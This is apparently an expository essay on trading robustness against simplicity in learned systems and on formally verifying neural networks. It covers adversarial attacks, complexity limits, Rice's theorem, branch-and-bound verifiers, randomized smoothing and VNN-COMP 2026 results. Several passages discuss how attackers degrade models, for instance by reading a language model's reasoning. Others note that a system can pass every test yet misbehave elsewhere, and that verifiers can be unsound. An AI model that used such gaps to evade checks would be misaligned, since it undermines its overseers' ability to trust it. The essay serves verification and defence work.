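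On ImageNet, the average robust network classified 73.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, 8.5 points fewer than its ordinary counterpart. It also classified 46.7% correctly when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255. Suppose that the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, which is not far from the truth under strong attacks. The robust network then has the better overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the pictures:

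81.6 × (1 − q) = 73.1 × (1 − q) + 46.7 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.15.

In a locked warehouse, q is probably close to zero, so adversarial training would make robot B's detector worse on average. In a public building, the average may be the wrong measure, because a single successful attack could injure someone. As with the two fire layouts, the better design depends on how often each disturbance occurs and how much harm it does.

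Bunzel's figures include no robust network newer than 2024, and about half of the matches use a similar design because nobody had published figures for the exact one, although the ImageNet matches are all exact. The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness seems to be shrinking. The robust ImageNet networks from 2019 classified 62.6% of ordinary pictures correctly on average, and those from 2024 classified 77.4%.

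Language models can also use more computation at run time by reasoning for longer before they answer, but the evidence that this improves robustness is mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found across 12 open models that longer reasoning helped against some attacks, made no difference to others, and reduced robustness when the attacker could read the reasoning. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that extra computation helps against attacks on images mainly when training has already made the model fairly robust.

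### When the simpler model is more robust

An older literature describes simple rules that outperform the alternatives. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) looked at predictions such as how well students would do. A proper linear model fits its weights to past cases, while an improper one uses weights that haven't been optimised, such as equal weights for all the test scores. Equal weights generally beat expert judges, and in some data sets they also beat the fitted weights on new cases.

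The explanation is the same as for the fire compartments. Fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, which don't recur when the sample is small or the population changes. Equal weights, like the even split, are somewhat less accurate on familiar cases but lose little accuracy when the cases change.

*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, makes a similar argument about financial regulation. Under international rules, regulators compared a bank's capital with its assets, weighting each asset by its estimated risk. A much simpler measure, the leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets. Among about a hundred large banks, the leverage ratio better distinguished those that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived. This evidence comes from a single crisis, though, and a bank that knows the regulator looks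 only at total assets can hold mostly the riskiest ones. A simple rule that forecasts well may work less well once people have a reason to get around it.

In the case of robot B, Dawes's argument fits the rangefinder much better than the camera. His method requires someone to choose a few measurements and to know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. That works for test scores, since higher scores suggest better students. A brighter pixel doesn't suggest an obstacle, so adding up a million pixels with equal weights wouldn't help detect one.

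Simple models don't generally do better in tests on changed data either. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) compared many kinds of model on tabular data whose source or population had changed since training. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally also more accurate on the changed data. Larger models also did better on Zimmerli and colleagues' corrupted and restyled pictures.

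Simplifying the task is more promising. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training on networks of the same design, which sorted CIFAR-10 images into two to ten classes. For a fair comparison, they counted only the attacks that confused one chosen class with the rest. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but networks with four or two classes were clearly more robust. Under ordinary training, by contrast, the extra classes slightly improved accuracy.

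Qian and colleagues then replaced one ten-class network with ten two-class networks and used the answer of the most confident one. Under one standard attack, the accuracy of a small network rose from 47.5% to 55.5%, and larger networks gained one or two points. It is debatable whether this result favours simpler systems. In terms of Alderson and Doyle's meanings of complexity, the system has more parts, but each part has a simpler task and a smaller range of behaviour.

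The result matters to the warehouse because the card requires only that the robot not touch an obstacle. Robot B doesn't have to tell a pallet from a ladder or a chair. If its engineers trained the detector to distinguish 80 kinds of object just because a public data set had 80 labels, they may have made it less robust.

### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports starting with the simplest design that might meet the card, and adding complexity only when that design can't withstand a listed disturbance. Before adding any, engineers should ask whether they could change the site or make the task easier. The evidence that robustness needs complexity is strong for learned classifiers of raw images but weak for systems that can measure the relevant quantity directly.

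Glass is the only item on the card that Robot A fails on. Taping the glass is the cheapest remedy. If the owner won't accept tape, the engineers could add an ultrasonic rangefinder, since glass reflects sound, and make the robot stop when either sensor reads 1.5 metres. They would have to test panes at an angle, which can send the echo to one side, but the stopping calculation would not change. A camera and a network with millions of parameters would be hard to justify for glass alone.

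Other items can't be handled by a simple rule. If the card required the robot to follow a worker's hand signals, the engineers would need a trained network, because no rule based on two distances could do it. They should be wary of the smallest network that scores well on ordinary pictures, because a small network is more likely to be fragile. They should compare several sizes and training methods under the disturbances on the card, and record how much each reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

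Engineers should check how wrong their forecast can be before the design they prefer stops being the better one. They can vary the assumed frequency of each disturbance and test the designs on disturbances they didn't use for tuning. In the fire compartment example, the four-and-one layout beats the even split as long as more than 80% of the fires start in the first hall, so an owner who isn't sure of that should space the walls evenly.

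## What added complexity costs the verifier

Someone can still check robot A's stopping rule in a minute if engineers give it an ultrasonic rangefinder, but not if they give it a neural network. The usual explanation is that the network is too complex. Computer scientists have tested this explanation by working out how quickly the effort of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. They found that the effort depends on the question as much as on the model.

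### Easy, hard and harder problems

A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Sorting a list is in P, since even an inefficient method takes only about four times as long when the list doubles. A problem belongs to NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

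In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means checking only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). Nobody has proved this, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts its probability at 96%.

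The label "NP-complete" describes a problem's worst cases. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work perfectly well on the problems people care about. The label also doesn't mean "takes exponential time". Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard NP-complete problem needs exponential time.

The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level up, contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. A chess player faces a problem of this form when looking for a move that is good whatever the opponent replies. Even a proposed solution is hard to check, because there may be a vast number of replies. Another class, #P, contains problems of counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one solution is easy.

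### Three questions about three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. Each takes a list of yes/no readings and returns a yes/no answer. A decision diagram is a flowchart of questions about the readings in which no question appears twice on the same path.

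Suppose a linear model receives five warning signals with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and stops the robot if the weights of the active signals add up to at least 5. If all five are active, the total is 11 and the robot stops. We can check how robust that decision is by counting the fewest signals that would have to flip to change it. We switch off the heaviest first. Without the 4 the total is 7, and without the 3 as well it is 4, so the smallest change is two signals, and no single faulty signal can cancel this stop.

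Someone investigating the stop might instead want the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest signals that guarantee the decision whatever the others do. No single signal is enough, but the signals with weights 4 and 3 are, because together they make 7. Finally, someone might want to know how many of the 32 possible combinations stop the robot. The answer is 20, but sorting the weights doesn't help find it, and the number of combinations doubles with every added signal.

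Barceló and colleagues found these classes:

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the answer | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations that give "yes" | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting the inputs that lead to "stop" is easy for a decision diagram because one can work backwards from the ends of the flowchart. At each question, the share of inputs that lead to "stop" is the average of the shares on its two branches. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the chosen readings must together block every path to the opposite answer, and one reading can block many paths. For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is co-NP-complete, so finding the smallest one is a level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

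Neural networks are never easier to verify than linear models or decision diagrams, which supports the common view that they are harder. A linear model is the easier of the two simple models when engineers must justify the robot's individual stops, but a decision diagram is easier when they must say how often it will stop.

The table measures effort relative to the size of the model, but a flowchart that did the job of a large network might itself be enormous. Counting for linear models is hard only when the weights have many digits. With small whole-number weights like those above, a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations reach each total. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational effort is the right measure of how well people can understand a model.

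### Easy parts that make a hard whole

Engineers often combine several models and let them vote because the combination tends to be more accurate. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harder this makes the same questions. For both decision trees and linear models, finding the smallest change is in P for a single model but NP-complete for an ensemble. Finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both kinds of ensemble, although it is in P for a single linear model.

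Verification becomes harder with as few as two linear models. Suppose a robot stops unless both models allow it to go. To turn "stop" into "go", a set of faults must push both models' totals below their thresholds. With one model, the verifier could find the smallest such set by flipping the signals with the largest weights first. But a signal with a large weight in one model may have a small weight in the other, so no single order always works for both.

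A set of decision trees is easier to analyse when it has fewer trees, but making the individual models smaller doesn't help in general, because a large enough number of tiny models is still hard to analyse. Three trees with 100 end points each have a million combinations of end points, which a computer can go through, while fifty such trees have 10¹⁰⁰. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found that adding networks causes no such jump in difficulty, since one network is already as hard to analyse as several. So when Qian and colleagues replaced one ten-class network with ten two-class networks, they didn't move these questions into a harder complexity class.

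A component can make verification harder even if it does not help decide the system's output. Many proofs and explanations cover inputs that would never occur, like the points in the safeNLP boxes that correspond to no sentence. One remedy is to train a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, to recognise these inputs, and then ignore them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that questions about the original model then become as hard as the same questions about the detector. In the paper's example, a decision tree tells pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. A computer can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer and from which no pixel can be dropped. But recognising every realistic 0 and 1 may take a deep network, and once the explanation depends on that network, the task is NP-hard. Restricting a specification to realistic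 inputs can therefore make it much harder to verify.

None of this matters much for a small system. Robot A with two rangefinders combines two models, but each has one threshold, so there are only four cases to check. With 20 yes/no signals there are about a million cases, which a computer can still check easily, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. The classes describe how the work grows, but engineers have to run a verifier on a particular network to find out whether it is too hard to verify.

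### Rice's theorem

A computer with enough time could settle every question so far by trying all the cases. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns questions that no computer can settle in general. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, adapted here to the warehouse. Suppose a checker could determine, for every possible controller program, whether it ever sends Go while an obstacle is within 1.5 metres. For any other program, X, we could write a controller that first runs X to the end and then sends Go whatever the rangefinder reads. This controller is unsafe if X finishes and safe if it doesn't, because then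 it never sends anything. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, because someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but an engineer can still prove that one particular controller is safe, or allow only programs that are easy to check. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Rice's theorem shows that no verifier can be both for all programs, but a sound verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible.

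The theorem does not apply to Robot B's detector. The detector has a fixed number of parameters and takes pictures of a fixed size, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and it is hard to verify because there are so many of them. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can write and run its own programs, at least if we treat its memory as unlimited.

### Short rules and long records

A system can be hard to verify even when its description is short. Conway's Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The R-pentomino, a starting pattern of only five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Enthusiasts have built patterns that work as logic gates and memory, so the game can run any computer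 program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

The question can be answered on a finite grid, because the pattern must eventually repeat, but a 10 by 10 grid already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

Something similar is true of the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that a small, simplified transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N measures its size. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. To check whether such a transformer accepts any input at all, a verifier may have to consider inputs about that long, and under standard assumptions the time needed grows doubly exponentially. Translating the transformer into a simpler kind of machine doesn't avoid the work, because the translation can be doubly exponentially larger. The result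 assumes that inputs can be any length, though, and models in use have a maximum.

A long description can be easy to check, and the argument of *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* goes wrong on this point. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The paper proves that a fixed sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "this record complies with the policy, and its complexity exceeds n" once n is large enough.

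To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for n equal to one billion. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, and print the record that the proof mentions. This program only has to contain the system's rules and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. Because it prints the record, the record's complexity is also less than a billion bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

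The paper's argument rules out only proofs that a record is complex, so it doesn't support the broader conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a certain complexity. Suppose robot A logs a distance and a command ten times a second for a day, and random noise in the readings makes the log impossible to compress. A few lines of code can still go through the 864,000 entries and check that every distance of 1.5 metres or less is paired with the command Stop, and the steps of that computation are a proof of compliance. This works even though nobody can prove that the log is incompressible. If the policy instead concerns everything a program will ever do, Rice's theorem may well prevent a general check, but it does so for short programs as well as long ones.

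### Systems that change, and systems with a wide scope

Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify a truly general AI system once and for all. For a system that doesn't change, the argument combines Rice's theorem with other classical results, including Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. It implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds on all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that a search can settle the question for any one finite configuration, though it may take impossibly long. A critic might consider this a large concession, since a builder usually has one configuration to deliver.

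According to the paper's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a self-rewriting system's next rewrite will preserve a safety property. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the rule for rewriting turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Engineers can avoid this by having the system install a new version only if it comes with a valid proof that the version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking each new version has no general guarantee of correctness. But if the proof checker is sound, the system never goes from safe to unsafe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The drawback is that the system will reject some safe improvements for lack of a proof.

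Another theorem in the paper shows that a system can pass every test in a finite set and misbehave on all other inputs. This extends Dijkstra's point about testing to systems that change. A proof can also start from how the program works, as the one for robot A does, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that any verifier that finishes must have this limitation. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges in the conclusion that whether a particular system ever behaves this way is an empirical question.

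The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a more general limit in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*:

C × S ≤ k

Here C, certainty, is 1 minus the probability of error on the worst possible input. S, scope, is the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of the sets of possible inputs and possible outputs, and k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all sufficiently expressive systems. Floridi offers no proof and suspects the relation is an empirical regularity.

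As it stands, the formula doesn't capture the idea. "All texts of up to a million characters" is a short description, so by this measure a chatbot has a smaller scope than a list of a thousand random part numbers. If the inputs and outputs each take at least one bit to describe, S is at least 2, and the formula requires certainty to be below one half for every system it covers. Judging certainty by the worst case is also harsh. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same picture has a certainty of 0 if it gets a single picture wrong.

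The informal idea is more plausible, but it fails for a sorting program, which accepts any list of numbers and has a short proof that it always puts them in order. The proof is possible because "in order" has an exact definition and the program has a structure that a proof can follow. Robot B's detector has neither advantage when it looks for people. So a wide range of inputs does not by itself make certainty impossible, and the conjecture is no reason to stop trying to verify a system whose task has an exact definition.

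### Checking the answer instead of the system

Engineers may be able to get around many of these limits by checking each output instead of verifying the system that produced it, just as we can check a completed Sudoku grid without verifying the person who solved it. They can require the system to supply a certificate with each output, meaning evidence that a simple program can check, and let the robot act only if the check succeeds.

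Suppose an agent plans the next minute for 20 robots, each moving at up to 2 metres per second. Nobody can prove that the agent always makes safe plans, so it has to supply a timetable of every robot's position at every tenth of a second. There are 190 pairs of robots and about 600 listed moments, so the checker computes some 114,000 distances, which takes a small fraction of a second. The checker must also allow for movement between the listed moments. Two robots can approach each other at up to 4 metres per second, and no moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a listed one, so they can come at most 0.2 metres closer than the timetable shows. If the timetable always leaves a gap of more than 0.2 metres between every pair, the robots will not collide as long as they keep to the plan, however complex the agent that made it.

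Mathematicians can already rely on some proofs from some of the most capable AI systems without knowing how the systems found them. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson notes that the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Certificates work best for claims that something exists, such as a collision-free plan. A claim that something doesn't exist, such as a pair of signals that would flip a model's decision, may have no short proof, which is the co-NP problem again. Perception is even harder to certify, because no simple program can confirm from the image that the detector hasn't missed a pane of glass. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests that companies pooling their sensor data could attach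 cryptographic proofs of compliance with agreed constraints, but a reading that satisfies all the constraints can still miss the glass.

The system also needs a fallback for when it has no certificate. Gumbau Mezquita points out that it will be unable to take some safe actions because their proofs are too complex. If a robot makes one plan a second, fails to certify one in a thousand, and stops after each failure, it will stop about every 17 minutes. That may be acceptable in the warehouse, but a designer who adds certificates should measure how often the robot stops before promising delivery times.

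## Verifying a neural network

Certificates can't provide a guarantee about robot B's detector, so engineers who want one have to analyse the network itself. This problem is NP-complete, so every known method will be impractically slow on some networks. On many others, verifiers now finish within seconds because they calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead of trying inputs one at a time.

### Bounds on a small network

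Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units, which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the inputs are scaled sensor readings and y is the speed that the network commands, in metres per second. The engineers want to prove that y is always below 2.5.

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of those before it. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is below 2.5. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1, and the intervals don't record that both units use the same x₂. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021)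 says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

Linear relaxation does keep track of the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which has the formula z/2 + 1. Putting this line in place of each unit gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out and the bound falls to 3, which is still too high. The remaining error comes from the bend in the ReLU. Once we assume that a unit's sum is positive (the unit is on) or negative (it is off), the unit has an exact formula and we don't need the line. Two units give four cases:

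| Units that are on | Formula for y | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so ten units give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number.

A unit is undecided only if its sum can be either positive or negative. If x₁ stayed between 0.6 and 1, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums would always be positive and y would be 2x₁. Smaller disturbances usually leave fewer units undecided, so a large network with a small disturbance can be easier to verify than a small network with a large disturbance.

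The same methods work for pictures. To prove that a picture keeps its label, engineers define y as the score of a rival label minus the score of the right one, and prove that y stays below zero.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, suppose the verifier first splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂ and can't exceed 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split this half on h₂. If h₁ is on, the relaxation still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits this half on h₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both parts. This leaves three final cases instead of four. In a large network, a tight bound near the start can remove an enormous number of cases.

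This procedure is called branch and bound. It is complete, because once the verifier has split every undecided unit, its bounds are exact and any case that still violates the property contains a real counterexample. The leading implementation, α,β-CROWN, is named after two sets of numbers it tunes to tighten the bounds.

The α values are slopes. If the output were h₁ − h₂ instead, an upper bound on it would need a lower bound on h₂, and any line α(x₁ − x₂) with α between 0 and 1 would be a valid one. Setting α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3 on the output, but α = ½ gives 2, the true maximum. The verifier searches for good slopes by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound, much as training adjusts parameters.

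The β values make use of earlier splits. Suppose the network had a third unit whose input is x₁, and consider the case in which h₁ and h₂ are both off. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most zero. Adding half of each shows that x₁ is at most zero, so the third unit must also be off. Plain bound propagation doesn't use these conditions, so it would still let x₁ range from −1 to 1, and the verifier would split the third unit unnecessarily. The β values are the multipliers in this sum, here ½ and ½. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning them at any time without losing soundness.

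Earlier verifiers handled such conditions with linear programming, which is accurate but hard to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Beta-CROWN* that their method was up to a thousand times faster on a standard set of image problems. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a later addition that reuses results from finished cases. For example, if the verifier has proved the property whenever units 5 and 9 are both on, it can exclude that combination everywhere else.

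### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound requires every parameter of the network and can take days. Randomized smoothing requires neither the parameters nor a search, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified system. This system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

A small change to the picture can't alter this vote much, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures largely overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, then the vote stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

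R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the copies with other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the change. That boundary is a distance R from the original picture, so a change smaller than R leaves more than half of the copies on the side with the original answer.

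Suppose colours run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25. The system picks a likely answer from a few copies, then tries 1,000 new copies and classifies all of them as "obstacle". We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, so R is about 0.62. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise R only to about 0.95.

The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 2 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 0.43, which the guarantee covers. For a million-pixel picture, the same change gives a distance of 13.6, far beyond the guarantee. So smoothing works well on large networks, but less well on large pictures if an attacker can alter every pixel.

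The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so Robot B would have to run its detector 1,000 times on each picture, or 30,000 times a second at 30 pictures a second. Its engineers would have to train the detector on noisy pictures, and heavy noise hides small obstacles.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The best-known verified networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the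 system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that when an intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Their verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. On average, each proof took about 11 minutes and required 1,240 splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Developers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the proof covers every encounter within the stated ranges, including those that fall between simulated ones.

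Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the engineers decided on reflection that this behaviour was acceptable. Verification had therefore exposed a fault in the specification.

The verifier took about four and a half days to prove a third property for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more. In 2026, with newer methods and hardware, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in a competition that allowed 116 seconds per problem. None of these proofs shows that the aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on how they move after the networks give their advice.

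### The 2026 competition

That competition was VNN-COMP, which the organisers have held every year since 2020. In 2026 thirteen verifiers took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, and the organisers ran every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The best verifier on each benchmark received 100, and the others received a proportional score, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The results of Ladner and colleagues include:

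| Verifier | Score | Problems settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, still settled 46%. Vibecheck came second, although Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers.

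The largest ordinary image classifier, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it. The proofs were easier than the network's size might suggest because the disturbances were limited, and some changed only a single pixel. Such a disturbance leaves most of the network's units fixed as either active or inactive.

Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, were harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for them has two networks, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Its designers simplified a normalisation step to make verification easier and allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 level out of 255. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 properties. The designers had excluded pictures for which a simple method could prove the property or an attack succeeded, so this success rate applies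 to hard cases rather than typical pictures.

No verifier proved any property in a benchmark of three networks that recognise traffic signs. α,β-CROWN worked as intended and showed that the networks weren't robust, finding counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems. Some of these problems allowed each colour value to change by up to 15 levels. The networks recognised between 81% and 96% of undisturbed German signs.

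### When verifiers are wrong

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The count includes missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show how often a verifier declared a false property proved. That is the dangerous kind of error, because an engineer can detect a bad counterexample by running the network on it but can't check a false proof this way. Agate's large number of wrong answers is due partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

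The ranking doesn't measure reliability either. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the language benchmark, safeNLP, and lost all its points there. It still came fourth because the organisers don't let a benchmark score fall below zero.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and otherwise the claimed proof stands. Under this rule, a verifier called ACT received full marks for claiming proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, because nobody produced a counterexample. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, but it made ten errors on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's designers warn that their benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. I would want an independent check before relying on the 77 additional proofs.

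Researchers therefore test verifiers on problems built to have known answers. *SoundnessBench* trains networks to contain hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only error came on the competition's version of this benchmark, which the verifier's own developers had proposed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs problems in which the property provably holds, and its tests exposed a programming bug and several numerical tolerance issues in popular verifiers.

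Numerical tolerances matter because computers round numbers. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after every step, and the order of additions can change the last digits. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in their own verifier but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the allowed inputs, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The new rules require a counterexample's input to lie strictly within the limits.

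A better safeguard would be for verifiers to supply a checkable certificate with each proof. The organisers list this as a long-term goal but don't yet require it.

### Language models

The two safeNLP networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist attacks. The proofs do not cover the embedding program, which is itself a language model.

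The competition has no benchmark in which a model writes text. One difficulty is specifying which texts a proof should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text up to a chosen length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

The verifier could look inside the model and calculate bounds, but the bounds get looser with every layer. Engineers could keep them tight by forcing the model to respond smoothly to its input. But the same paper argues that this would blur the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier words. A model often needs to pick out one exact word, such as "not".

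The paper recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a short exact description. For example, a warehouse agent might accept only order numbers made of two letters and six digits. A pattern of eight symbols describes all 676 million of these, and a verifier may be able to use that structure. This could become useful for narrow tasks, but it offers little for an agent that reads whatever a supplier chooses to write. I know of no proof comparable to those for ACAS Xu that covers a full-size language model in open conversation.

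### Training a network to be provable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the computer calculates bounds like those in the example for each training picture, and adjusts the parameters to tighten the bounds as well as to reduce errors. As with adversarial training, this usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, each tested on 10,000 pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved within 1,000 seconds that no allowed disturbance changes the answer. TinyImageNet is a collection of small pictures in 200 classes.

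| Pictures and allowed change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
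| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

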